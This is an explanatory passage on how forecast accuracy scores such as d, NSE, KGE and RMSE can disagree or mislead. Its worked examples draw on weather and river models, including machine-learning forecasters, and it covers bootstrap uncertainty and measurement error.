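For normally distributed observations, m is √(2/π) = 0.80 and the maximum is 0.44. For any distribution, the mean absolute deviation cannot exceed the standard deviation, so no constant forecast can score above 0.5. The formula also gives k and 1/k the same score. With normal data, a constant that misses the mean by a third of a standard deviation and one that misses it by three standard deviations both score 0.32, although the second has nine times the MSE.

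Tyralis and Papacharalampous checked the result by drawing 1,000 values from a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. They computed the mean and standard deviation of the first 500 and used them to make three constant forecasts of the other 500:

| Constant forecast | MSE | d |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1.02 | 0.10 |
| Mean minus one standard deviation | 1.86 | 0.44 |
| Mean plus one standard deviation | 2.15 | 0.44 |

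The mean forecast scored 0.10 rather than zero because the means of the first and second halves differed by about 0.07 standard deviations. Even this small difference is enough because d rises steeply on both sides of the observed mean.

They call the result less paradoxical once one accepts that every measure has its own best forecast, which for d is the mean plus or minus one standard deviation. This is true but does little to defend d, because nobody with a practical decision to make is likely to want a forecast deliberately set one standard deviation from the mean, with the forecaster free to choose above or below.

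### Damped forecasts and full-size ones

The same thing happens with forecasts that contain information, where it is harder to spot. These cases matter more because few modellers submit constant forecasts.

Take forecasts that have no bias, a correlation of 0.6 with the observations, and a joint normal distribution with them (a plot of one against the other is an elliptical cloud). The forecaster can shrink or stretch them about their mean without changing the correlation. Let s be the standard deviation of the forecasts divided by that of the observations. Subich, Husain and colleagues (2025), in *Fixing the Double Penalty in Data-Driven Weather Forecasting*, use this case to explain why training on squared error produces smooth forecasts. In units of sₒ²,

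MSE = s² + 1 − 2sr

which is lowest when s = r, as Gupta and colleagues also found. Here the best forecasts vary only 0.6 times as much as the weather.

The index d needs one more quantity, the average product of the two distances from the mean, |Pᵢ − P̄| · |Oᵢ − Ō|, divided by sₚsₒ. Call it a. For a joint normal distribution it equals (2/π)(√(1 − r²) + r arcsin r), or 0.755 when r is 0.6. The average squared potential error is then s² + 1 + 2sa, and

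d = 2(r + a)/(s + 1/s + 2a)

The sum s + 1/s plays the same part as k + 1/k did for constant forecasts, so d is highest when s is 1 and the forecasts vary exactly as much as the observations. This is true of any unbiased forecasts, normal or not, because stretching them leaves both r and a unchanged. The table gives three versions of the same forecasts, with the RMSE in observed standard deviations:

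| Spread of forecasts, s | RMSE | NSE | d | d1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 (damped) | 0.80 | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.50 |
| 1.0 (full size) | 0.89 | 0.20 | 0.77 | 0.55 |
| 1.67 (exaggerated) | 1.33 | −0.78 | 0.72 | 0.50 |

The damped forecasts have the lowest RMSE, and the full-size forecasts have the highest d. The rankings still differ when absolute values replace squares. The full-size forecasts also have the highest d1, while the damped ones have the lowest MAE, which is 0.80 times the RMSE for normal errors.

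The last row is the most worrying because the exaggerated forecasts have the same d as the damped ones, although their RMSE is two thirds higher and they are less accurate than a constant forecast of the mean. The Thornthwaite estimates at Baton Rouge also had exaggerated swings, which made their d higher than their accuracy warranted.

For the winter forecasts too, stretching the best linear correction to match the observed spread raises d from 0.83 to 0.86, even though it also raises the MSE.

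### Caution or realistic spread

A cautious forecast can have a lower average squared error than a bold one. Suppose a storm will raise the wind by 10 metres per second in one of two towns, each equally likely to be hit. A forecaster who names one town has a total squared error of 0 if right and 200 if wrong, or 100 on average. Forecasting no storm gives an error of 100 whichever town is hit. Forecasting an extra 5 metres per second in both towns gives an error of only 25 + 25 = 50, even though that outcome cannot happen. Meteorologists speak of a "double penalty" because a misplaced storm adds to the error twice, once in the town it hit and once in the town where it was forecast.

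The cautious forecast suits someone whose losses grow with the square of the error, but it is useless for judging the storm's strength. Subich and colleagues give a real example from Hurricane Ian, the most intense Atlantic hurricane of 2022. Five days ahead, the machine-learning model GraphCast predicted the storm's position to within about 125 km but made the storm unrealistically weak.

They then retrained GraphCast with a different penalty. For unbiased forecasts, the formula for the MSE that Gupta and colleagues used can be written as

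MSE = (s − 1)² + 2s(1 − r)

in the same units as before. The second term shrinks when the forecasts do, which is why damping pays. Subich and colleagues replaced the s in that term with s² or 1, whichever is larger, so that damping no longer reduces it. (They apply the formula separately to weather patterns of each size, from continents down to small storms.) With r at 0.6, the new penalty is 0.96 for the damped forecasts, 0.80 for the full-size ones and 2.67 for the exaggerated ones.

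The retrained model located the tropical cyclones of summer 2022 as accurately as the original and predicted their strength much more accurately. Its extremes of wind speed were also more realistic, while both versions gave realistic extremes of temperature. Subich and colleagues report that the model's effective resolution improved from 1,250 km to 160 km, but they define the two figures differently. The first is the scale at which the original forecasts had lost a quarter of the observed variability, and the second is the scale below which the new forecasts had too much variability. The resolution did improve, but because the definitions differ, describing the improvement as eightfold is probably too precise.

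*Learning to Advect* (2026), a paper on another machine-learning weather model, warns of the same problem in model comparisons. It reports that two competing models, Baguan and FuXi, lose much of their variability after about the fifth day for several weather variables, and notes that such models can still have a favourable RMSE.

There are good reasons to want realistic spread, but they don't justify using d, because the ratio of the standard deviations, sₚ/sₒ, measures spread directly. The ratio also distinguishes too little spread (0.6) from too much (1.67), which d cannot. A modeller who reports it beside the RMSE lets readers decide how much accuracy to give up for realism.

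### Where the conflict fades

As with the Kling–Gupta efficiency, the accuracy lost by stretching the forecasts to full spread depends on the correlation. Stretching raises the RMSE by 12% when r is 0.6 but by only 1.3% when r is 0.95, so with highly correlated forecasts it hardly matters whether a modeller tunes for low squared error or for high d.

Tyralis and Papacharalampous tested this by simulation. They generated 4,000 outcomes from a straight line plus strongly skewed errors, fitted new lines to half of them, and scored the lines on the other half. They did this for three slopes, since a steeper line makes the outcome more predictable. The slopes and errors imply correlations of roughly 0.03, 0.3 and 0.7.

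| True slope | MSE, line fitted to squared error | MSE, line fitted to d | d, line fitted to squared error | d, line fitted to d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 580 | 1,003 | 0.03 | 0.29 |
| 6 | 580 | 819 | 0.33 | 0.53 |
| 20 | 580 | 642 | 0.80 | 0.84 |

The line fitted to d has a 73% higher MSE in the least predictable case and an 11% higher MSE in the most predictable. In the least predictable case, its slope is 12.5, about 20 times the true value, and its forecasts are too low by 16.6 on average. These forecasts therefore combine the exaggerated swings of the last example with the shift away from the mean that raised the score of constant forecasts. When the true slope is steepest, the average error is only −0.3.

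Their variant of d, which uses overall distances instead of adding distances pair by pair, avoids most of the shift. Fitting a straight line to maximise it gives the least-squares forecasts stretched to the observed spread. These forecasts also maximise the Kling–Gupta efficiency, so the two scores conflict with squared error in the same way.

Real river models often have high correlations. Tyralis and Papacharalampous calibrated GR4J, which computes daily flow from rainfall and potential evapotranspiration, on data from 2000 to 2008 for ten French catchments. They calibrated it three times for each catchment, using squared error, d and their variant of d. Each version scored best on the measure used to calibrate it, but by a small margin. Calibrating on d raised the MSE by 0.6% to 4.4% compared with calibrating on squared error. The values of d ranged from 0.94 to 0.99, so there was little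 room for the versions to differ.

In the test period, 2009 to 2018, the versions calibrated on the variant of d unexpectedly had a lower MSE than those calibrated on squared error in seven of the ten catchments, and so did the versions calibrated on d itself. In those seven the MSE was 2% to 9% lower, and in one of the other three it was 8% higher. Tyralis and Papacharalampous attribute this to the similarity of the versions and to differences between the two periods. That seems right, because a fair coin would come up heads at least seven times in ten tosses 17% of the time.

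Bias may explain part of what changed between the periods. The versions calibrated on squared error underestimated the flow in nine of the ten catchments during the test. The other versions simulated slightly more flow, so their bias was smaller in all nine, but the difference was too small to account for most of the gain in MSE. In a decade when the model overestimated the flow, the result might have been reversed.

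The French experiment shows only that two measures based on squared errors in the same flows lead to similar models when the correlation is high. Measures that weight the flows differently can lead to very different models. In *Metrics that matter*, Wagener, Knoben and colleagues (2026) calibrated 47 river models on ten catchments worldwide with eight measures, including the NSE, the Kling–Gupta efficiency and a version of each computed from transformed flows. For each combination of model, catchment and measure, they kept the best 500 parameter sets and checked how well these reproduced 15 flow characteristics, such as variability and the share of flow that comes from groundwater and other slow sources.

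The catchment mattered most, but the choice of measure often mattered more than the choice of model. No measure was best for all 15 characteristics, although some characteristics, particularly those that describe variability, changed little between measures. Hydrologists usually put much more effort into justifying their models than their measures. In an informal review of 60 studies, Wagener and colleagues found that most gave little or no reason for their choice of measure.

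### Which model is best at forecasting record heat?

In a recent comparison of four weather models, the best model depended on how the researchers measured squared error. *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (Biegert, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested HRES, ECMWF's high-resolution physical model, against the machine-learning models Pangu-Weather, GraphCast and Aurora. All four forecast one to ten days ahead from the same 708 starting times in 2022. The researchers counted an observation as a record if it was more extreme than any from 1979 to 2017 for the same place and calendar month.

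Over all temperature forecasts, HRES had a marginally lower MSE one day ahead and Aurora had the lowest at longer range. For records, the ranking depended on which of two versions of squared error was used. HRES generally did best for heat, cold and wind when the squared error was averaged only over cases in which a record occurred. Aurora generally did best on the threshold-weighted squared error, which also takes account of records that a model forecast but that never happened. On this second measure, HRES did considerably worse at longer range than all three machine-learning models.

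The percentages that Biegert and colleagues report for heat records explain the reversal. Converted to counts per 100 records observed, they are:

| | Records forecast correctly | Records missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| HRES | 53 | 47 | 99 |
| GraphCast | 30 | 70 | 30 |
| Aurora | 27 | 73 | 11 |
| Pangu-Weather | 18 | 82 | 18 |

HRES correctly predicted about twice as many heat records as Aurora, but it also issued about nine times as many false alarms. A measure restricted to observed records omits those false alarms. It therefore gives forecasters a reason to exaggerate, a problem that statisticians call the forecaster's dilemma. If only days above a threshold count, the best-scoring forecast for every day is the average outcome of days above that threshold, even when such a day is unlikely.

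The threshold-weighted version is not neutral either. For a heat record with threshold t, its penalty is

(O − t)₊² − (P − t)₊² − 2(O − P)(P − t)₊

where (z)₊ means z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. With a threshold of 40 degrees, three forecasts that are all wrong by 2 degrees get these penalties:

| Forecast | Observation | | Ordinary squared error | Observed records only | Threshold-weighted |
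|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 41 | 43 | Correct forecast of a record | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 39 | 41 | Miss | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| 41 | 39 | False alarm | 4 | Not counted | 3 |

A false alarm receives three times the penalty of a miss of the same size. A forecaster still minimises the expected penalty by reporting the mean, which suits models trained on squared error, as Biegert and colleagues acknowledge. But few people responsible for public safety would choose that ratio, because failing to open cooling centres in record heat may lead to deaths, while opening them unnecessarily wastes some money.

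Users can choose between the two forecasts using the counts of misses and false alarms. For every 100 records, HRES misses 26 fewer than Aurora and issues 88 more false alarms. If all misses cost the same and all false alarms cost the same, HRES is the better choice when a miss costs more than about 3.3 times as much as a false alarm. Below that ratio, Aurora is better.

There may be no need to choose, however. Biegert and colleagues also split each model's threshold-weighted score into a part for the information in its forecasts and a part for miscalibration, which recalibration could remove. The models' forecasts contained roughly the same information about records, though Pangu-Weather's contained somewhat less, and most of the difference in scores came from miscalibration. A city that prefers false alarms to misses could therefore probably use Aurora and issue a warning whenever its forecast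 comes close to the record.

The test covers only one year and one physical model, and the observations come from the analyses that ECMWF uses to start HRES, which may help HRES slightly. Biegert and colleagues think the choice of measure explains why earlier studies disagreed about machine-learning models and extremes. Zhang and co-authors found these models worse than physical ones at forecasting records, while Olivetti and Messori found them marginally better for the most extreme 5% of heat and wind. The choice of measure can't fully explain why these two studies disagreed, because both scored only the extremes that occurred. The difference between a record and a one-in-twenty event probably matters too.

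### Two efficiencies and a few rivers

River forecasters face a similar choice between the NSE and the Kling–Gupta efficiency (KGE). Ozer, Papp and colleagues (2026), in *RiverFormer*, compared a new neural network, RiverFormer, with three other machine-learning models and the physics-based system GloFAS at 1,033 river gauges, from October 2020 to October 2021. RiverFormer had the highest median score on both measures over all the gauges, but not in every region. At the 61 gauges in Oceania, the winner depended on the measure:

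| Oceania | Median NSE | Median KGE |
|---|---|---|
| ED-LSTM, an older type of neural network | 0.388 | 0.433 |
| RiverFormer | 0.350 | 0.515 |

A second test, which ran until May 2023 and left out one of the machine-learning models, showed a larger contrast in South America. GloFAS had the best median KGE there, 0.615, but a median NSE of −0.217, which is worse than forecasting the mean flow. RiverMamba had the best NSE, 0.575, and a KGE of 0.595.

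Bias in a steady river can produce such a result. Suppose a river has a mean flow of 100 units and a standard deviation of 20, and a model reproduces the flow perfectly except that it always adds 25. The KGE is 0.75 because it compares the bias with the mean flow, while the NSE is 1 − 25²/20² = −0.56 because it compares the bias with the variation in the flow. A water manager who needs to know the total supply may be able to accept an error of 25%, especially since subtracting 25 would remove it. The uncorrected forecasts would badly mislead someone who wants to know whether this week's flow will be higher or lower than usual, because nearly all of them would be above the river's mean flow.

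It is unclear whether GloFAS has this fault in South America, which had only nine gauges in that test. Ozer and colleagues advise caution about the region's changing rankings. The reversal in Oceania also disappeared over the longer period, when RiverFormer led ED-LSTM at the same number of gauges on both the NSE (0.493 against 0.459) and the KGE (0.565 against 0.512).

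## Comparing scores across places, periods and studies

At the river gauges in Oceania, RiverFormer and the older neural network both had a higher median NSE over the longer test than over the first year. This does not prove that they forecast the flow more accurately in the later years. Since the NSE equals 1 − RMSE²/sₒ², it rises when the errors shrink, but also when the observed flow varies more. Suppose a temperature model has an RMSE of 2 degrees at each of four places. For the last column, assume unbiased forecasts that vary as much as the observations and have a joint normal distribution with them:

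| Observed standard deviation | RMSE | NSE | d |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| 5 | 2 | 0.84 | 0.96 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.56 | 0.88 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0.71 |

Judged by the NSE, the model seems excellent at the first place and useless at the last. Both judgments are right in a sense, because an error of 2 degrees is small where the temperature varies widely and large where it hardly changes. But for someone deciding whether to cover their tomatoes, the forecasts are equally accurate at all four places.

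One model can therefore have both a higher NSE and a higher RMSE than another, but only if they are tested on different observations. A model with an RMSE of 3 degrees has an NSE of 0.91 if the standard deviation of the observations is 10 degrees. A second model with an RMSE of 2 degrees has an NSE of only 0.56 if the standard deviation is 3 degrees.

The choice of period has the same effect. Take the six winter days and add six summer days that are exactly 20 degrees warmer, in both the forecasts and the observations, so that the errors are the same again:

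| | Winter only | Summer only | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAE | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| RMSE | 2.24 | 2.24 | 2.24 |
| r | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.98 |
| NSE | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.95 |
| E1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.80 |
| d | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.99 |

The baseline is much worse in the last column than in the other two, because it is now a forecast of 11.5 degrees for every day of both seasons. The forecasts themselves are no better there. A study that covers whole years usually reports higher scores than one that covers a single season, even for the same model.

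### Should hydrologists give up efficiency scores?

Williams (2025), in *Friends don't let friends use NSE or KGE for hydrologic model accuracy evaluation*, argued that NSE and KGE mix a model's accuracy with the variability of the flow, and that hydrologists should use the RMSE and the MAE instead. The best argument for this view is that maps of NSE are easy to misread. If the scores are high in the mountains and low on the plains, most readers will assume that the model works better in the mountains, but the scores may differ only because snowmelt makes mountain rivers vary more. A water manager also can't tell from an NSE of 0.8 how many cubic metres per second to allow for error.

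Clark, Knoben and colleagues (2026), in *Comment on Williams (2025)*, accept that hydrologists often do too little to interpret their scores. Their strongest reply is that the RMSE also mixes accuracy with variability. Suppose a large river's flow has a standard deviation of 400 cubic metres per second and its model has an RMSE of 100, while a brook's flow has a standard deviation of 0.8 and its model has an RMSE of 0.6. The brook model's RMSE is 167 times smaller, mostly because a brook carries so little water, so a map of RMSE would largely show where the big rivers are. The river's model has the better NSE, at 0.94 compared with 0.44 for the brook's.

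Dividing the RMSE by the mean flow would remove the effect of the river's size, but forecasts for a steady river would still score better than those for an erratic one, because steady flow is easier to forecast. I know of no simple formula that separates the quality of the model from the difficulty of forecasting the river.

Clark and colleagues also value the NSE and the KGE because they give modellers a standard test. Gründemann, Knoben and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking large-domain model performance under sampling uncertainty*, similarly describe the scores as an informal shared test environment that hydrologists have long relied on. (Melsen, Puy and colleagues (2025), in *The rise of the Nash-Sutcliffe efficiency in hydrology*, look to social factors to explain why the NSE became so common.) But the test is standard only if the rivers and dates are the same too. On one river over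 fixed dates, the NSE and the RMSE rank models identically, so results are comparable mostly because the data set is shared. The NSE becomes useful for averaging over many rivers, since the largest ones would dominate an average of RMSEs.

Williams is right that an NSE by itself does not measure accuracy, and Clark and colleagues are right that switching to the RMSE would not make different rivers comparable. A modeller can address both points by publishing the RMSE and the standard deviation of the observations for each river. Readers can calculate the NSE from these two numbers, but they cannot calculate the RMSE from the NSE alone.

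Comparing a model with simple methods on the same river is a better way to find out where it could improve. Gründemann and colleagues did this in about 4,900 basins for the National Water Model, which forecasts river flow across the United States. The simple methods included the long-term mean flow, rainfall multiplied by the fraction that usually reaches the river, and a two-parameter model. The comparison pointed to considerable limits on the National Water Model's performance in about a third of the basins used to calibrate it, and in about half of those where its parameters came from elsewhere.

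The basins where a simple method beat the National Water Model overlapped only partly with those where the model scored low. Modellers who used a map of raw scores to choose which basins to work on would therefore have chosen some of the wrong ones. However, the comparison used daily averages, and forecasters mostly use the model for flood peaks that rise and fall within a day, so the model may be more useful to them than these results suggest.

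### Fixed pass marks

Many modellers want a fixed threshold for deciding whether a model is good enough. In 2007 Moriasi and colleagues proposed several in *Model evaluation guidelines for systematic quantification of accuracy in watershed simulations*. They judged a simulation of river flow satisfactory if its NSE was above 0.50, its RMSE was at most 0.70 times the observed standard deviation, and its total flow was within 25% of the observed total. The first two conditions are almost the same, because an RMSE of 0.70 standard deviations gives an NSE of 0.51.

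The limits on bias depend partly on how accurately people can measure each quantity, and are 55% for sediment and 70% for nitrogen and phosphorus. Looser limits make sense where measurements are poor, but a model that meets the limit for nitrogen may still be badly wrong about how much reaches a lake.

Moriasi and another group of colleagues revised the thresholds in 2015. For flow from whole river basins, they kept the minimum NSE at 0.50 and tightened the limit on bias to 15%. For models of single fields, they recommended a monthly d above 0.75 and a squared correlation above 0.70. They based the thresholds on earlier recommendations, published results for four widely used models and their own modelling experience, and they advised caution in applying the thresholds to other models.

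Marks of this kind show how a result compares with what other modellers have published. That is useful to know, although published results probably look better than typical ones, since few people write papers about models that failed. The marks don't show whether a model has learned anything about the river. On the Drance, the average flow for each calendar day scored 0.84 with no model at all, well above 0.50. The mark for d is weaker still. Thornthwaite's method at Baton Rouge had a d of 0.82 and would have passed, although its NSE was −0.30. (It would have failed on its squared correlation, 0.66, but only just.)

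Air-quality modellers use similar benchmarks for the weather data that they feed into their models, because a pollution model with the wrong wind will send the smoke to the wrong town. The usual ones date from 2001:

| | Mean bias, at most | Average error, at most | d, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature | 0.5 K | MAE of 2 K | 0.8 |
| Wind speed | 0.5 m/s | RMSE of 2 m/s | 0.6 |
| Wind direction | 10° | MAE of 30° | none |
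| Humidity | 1 g/kg | MAE of 2 g/kg | 0.6 |

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA, 2016) reports that two studies derived such benchmarks from published evaluations of the weather models MM5 and RAMS. The agency had set no official criteria of its own. It says the benchmarks are meant to put results into context, not to pass or fail a model.

The table of four places shows why that caution is justified. An RMSE of 2 degrees meets the benchmark for temperature error at every place, because the MAE cannot exceed the RMSE. Yet d falls from 0.99 at the most variable place to 0.71 at the least variable, so the same errors would meet the benchmark for d in a continental interior and miss it on a mild coast. For wind speed, the benchmark for d is too lenient. Under the table's assumptions, forecasts with a correlation of only 0.33 reach the required d of 0.6, but their NSE is −0.34, which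 means they are less accurate than always forecasting the mean wind speed.

In practice, benchmarks are easily treated as pass marks. EPA outlines a procedure in which a modeller checks that the weather data fall within the benchmarks, and only then passes them to CALMET, a program that adapts coarse winds to the local terrain. The modeller then scores CALMET's winds, which should be at least as good as the input data. This second check is sounder because it compares two scores for the same place and dates, so differences in the weather cannot distort it.

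How accurate the winds need to be depends on the decision. EPA describes a case where modellers ran CALMET twice with the same weather-model data, once with weather-station observations blended in and once without. On some days the resulting visibility estimates differed so much that the difference might have changed a ruling on pollution controls. Harmel (2014) notes more generally that a model for legal or regulatory use may have to meet a high standard, while a lower one will probably do for exploratory work.

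### How few days can decide a score

Another problem with a pass mark of 0.50 is that modellers often cannot tell 0.48 from 0.52, because the score would have been different in another decade with different floods. Clark, Vogel and colleagues (2021), in *The abuse of popular performance metrics in hydrologic modeling*, found that this sampling uncertainty was substantial for the NSE and the KGE in a large sample of river basins. Squared errors in river flow have heavy tails, so a few enormous errors can largely determine the score.

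*Introducing the Model Fidelity Metric* (Wu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) summarises the results for the 671 American basins in that study. Fewer than 0.5% of the pairs of simulated and observed flows accounted for half of the total squared error. In more than half of the basins, the 90% intervals for the NSE and the KGE were wider than 0.1.

In ten years of daily data, 0.5% is 18 days, which may belong to only a few floods. If the model's NSE is 0.80, predicting those 18 days perfectly and leaving the other 3,634 unchanged would raise it to 0.90.

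Absolute error depends much less on a few extreme days. If 0.5% of the days supply half of the squared error, the typical error on those days is about 14 times as large as on the others. If the errors within each group are equal in size, those days supply less than 7% of the total absolute error. This is a good reason to report E1 or the MAE for rivers, unless the user cares about the floods. In that case, no choice of measure can avoid the uncertainty, because ten years contain few large floods.

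### The bootstrap, step by step

The bootstrap estimates sampling uncertainty from the data themselves. Willmott and colleagues recommended it in 1985 because it works for any score and needs no assumption about the shape of the distribution. For the MAE of the six winter forecasts, it goes like this:

1. Write each day's forecast and observation on a slip of paper, and put the six slips in a hat.
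2. Draw a slip, note what it says and put it back. Do this six times. Some days will usually come up more than once and others not at all.
3. Compute the score from the six pairs drawn. If the draws are days 5, 2, 5, 6, 3 and 1, the errors are 0, 2, 0, 3, 2 and 3 degrees, and the MAE is 1.67.
4. Repeat the second and third steps thousands of times, which is a job for a computer, and sort the scores.
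5. Discard the lowest 2.5% and the highest 2.5%. The range of the rest is a 95% interval.

Six pairs allow 46,656 possible sequences of draws, few enough to work out the result exactly. The interval runs from 1.17 to 2.67 degrees, so six days give very little information about the forecaster's long-run MAE of around 2.

For the NSE or d, the modeller has to draw each forecast together with its observation and recompute the observed mean for every new sample. If the draws are days 3, 4, 4, 5, 6 and 6, the MSE is 5, as in the original data, but the NSE is −3.09 instead of 0.44 because the sample includes neither of the two cold days and its observations hardly vary.

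To compare two models, the modeller draws the same days for both, subtracts one score from the other, and finds the interval for the difference. If the interval excludes zero, the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. Willmott and colleagues described this test but did not run it on their two wind models, because the models' separate intervals were far apart. The 95% interval for the MAE was 6.26 to 6.80 metres per second for the rule of thumb and 4.60 to 4.97 for the statistical model. They left open whether a difference of about 2 metres per second matters, since that depends on what the wind forecasts are used for.

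When separate intervals overlap, they can hide a consistent difference between forecasters. Suppose a second winter forecaster missed by half a degree more than the first on each of the six days. The second forecaster's MAE is 2.5, with an interval from 1.67 to 3.17, which overlaps most of the first forecaster's interval. But the first forecaster's MAE is lower by 0.5 in every possible resample of the days.

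Two models often have large errors in the same floods, and much of the uncertainty then cancels when one subtracts their scores. If their large errors occur in different floods, the uncertainty does not cancel, and even a difference of more than 0.1 in NSE may be due to chance. The intervals in the American basins therefore do not mean that a difference of less than 0.1 is always due to chance, though Wu and colleagues suggest that such differences may be insignificant. Only the interval for the difference itself can show whether chance is a plausible explanation.

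### Why the draws should come in blocks

Errors in weather and river forecasts are rarely independent from one day to the next. If a model is too cold on Monday because it missed a warm front, it will probably be too cold on Tuesday as well. The ordinary bootstrap draws days one at a time, as if they were independent, which breaks up these runs of similar errors and makes the intervals too narrow.

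A rough formula shows how much this can matter. If the sizes of successive errors have a correlation of ρ, which fades steadily at longer gaps, then n errors are worth about

n(1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ)

independent ones for estimating the MAE. If ρ was 0.8 for the errors of the two wind models, which is only a guess, the 728 observations were worth about 81, and the true intervals were three times as wide as the published ones. They would run from about 5.7 to 7.3 metres per second for the rule of thumb and from 4.2 to 5.3 for the statistical model. These still don't overlap, so the conclusion survives.

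The remedy is to draw whole blocks of the record, each longer than the runs of similar errors. Blocks of a few weeks may be enough for daily weather. For rivers, a whole year is a natural choice because it also keeps the seasons in their usual proportions, but ten years of data then provide only ten blocks to draw from, so the interval itself is uncertain. A bootstrap also cannot include a flood larger than those on record.

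Modellers no longer need to program this themselves. RDocumentation's *gumboot* (2025) describes a free R package that accompanies the 2021 study of American basins and estimates the sampling uncertainty of scores such as the NSE and the KGE. (It owes its name to the use of bootstraps on watery problems.)

Large differences between scores can remain clear even when sampling uncertainty is wide. Gründemann and colleagues allowed for this uncertainty in their test of the National Water Model and found that in most basins the model was still clearly better or clearly worse than the simple methods, though many cases remained doubtful. The uncertainty matters most in the comparisons that modellers tend to publish, where a new model beats an old one by 0.02.

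### Errors in the observations

So far the observations have counted as the truth. Suppose instead that each observation is the true value plus a measurement error that averages zero, has a standard deviation of σₑ, and is unrelated to the forecast and the true value. The cross term then averages zero, and over a long record

MSE against the observations = MSE against the truth + σₑ²

A thermometer with a σₑ of 1 degree therefore adds 1 to the MSE of every model. A model with a measured RMSE of 2 degrees has a true RMSE of √(4 − 1) = 1.73. Even a perfect model would have a measured RMSE of 1, and so its NSE could not reach 1:

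| Observed standard deviation | NSE of a perfect model when σₑ is 1 |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.99 |
| 3 | 0.89 |
| 2 | 0.75 |

This is another reason why scores tend to be lower where the observations vary little, so a pass mark can be harder to reach there. Random measurement errors do not favour one model over another on average, since they add the same amount to each model's MSE.

Measurement errors in the same direction are more dangerous. The six winter forecasts seem to run 1 degree too cold. If the thermometer read 1 degree too warm, the forecasts had no bias at all, and their true MSE was 4 instead of 5. A modeller who added 1 degree to correct them would make them worse, even though every score measured against that thermometer would improve.

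River flow data are especially prone to this problem. Hydrologists usually record the water level each day and convert it to a flow, using a curve fitted to occasional direct measurements. Few of those measurements come from the height of a great flood, so the curve is often least reliable on the days that can decide an NSE. The bootstrap cannot reveal such an error, because every resample that includes the flood repeats the same wrong value. A modeller can get a rough idea of the danger by raising and lowering the largest observed flows within plausible limits and checking whether the same model still scores best.
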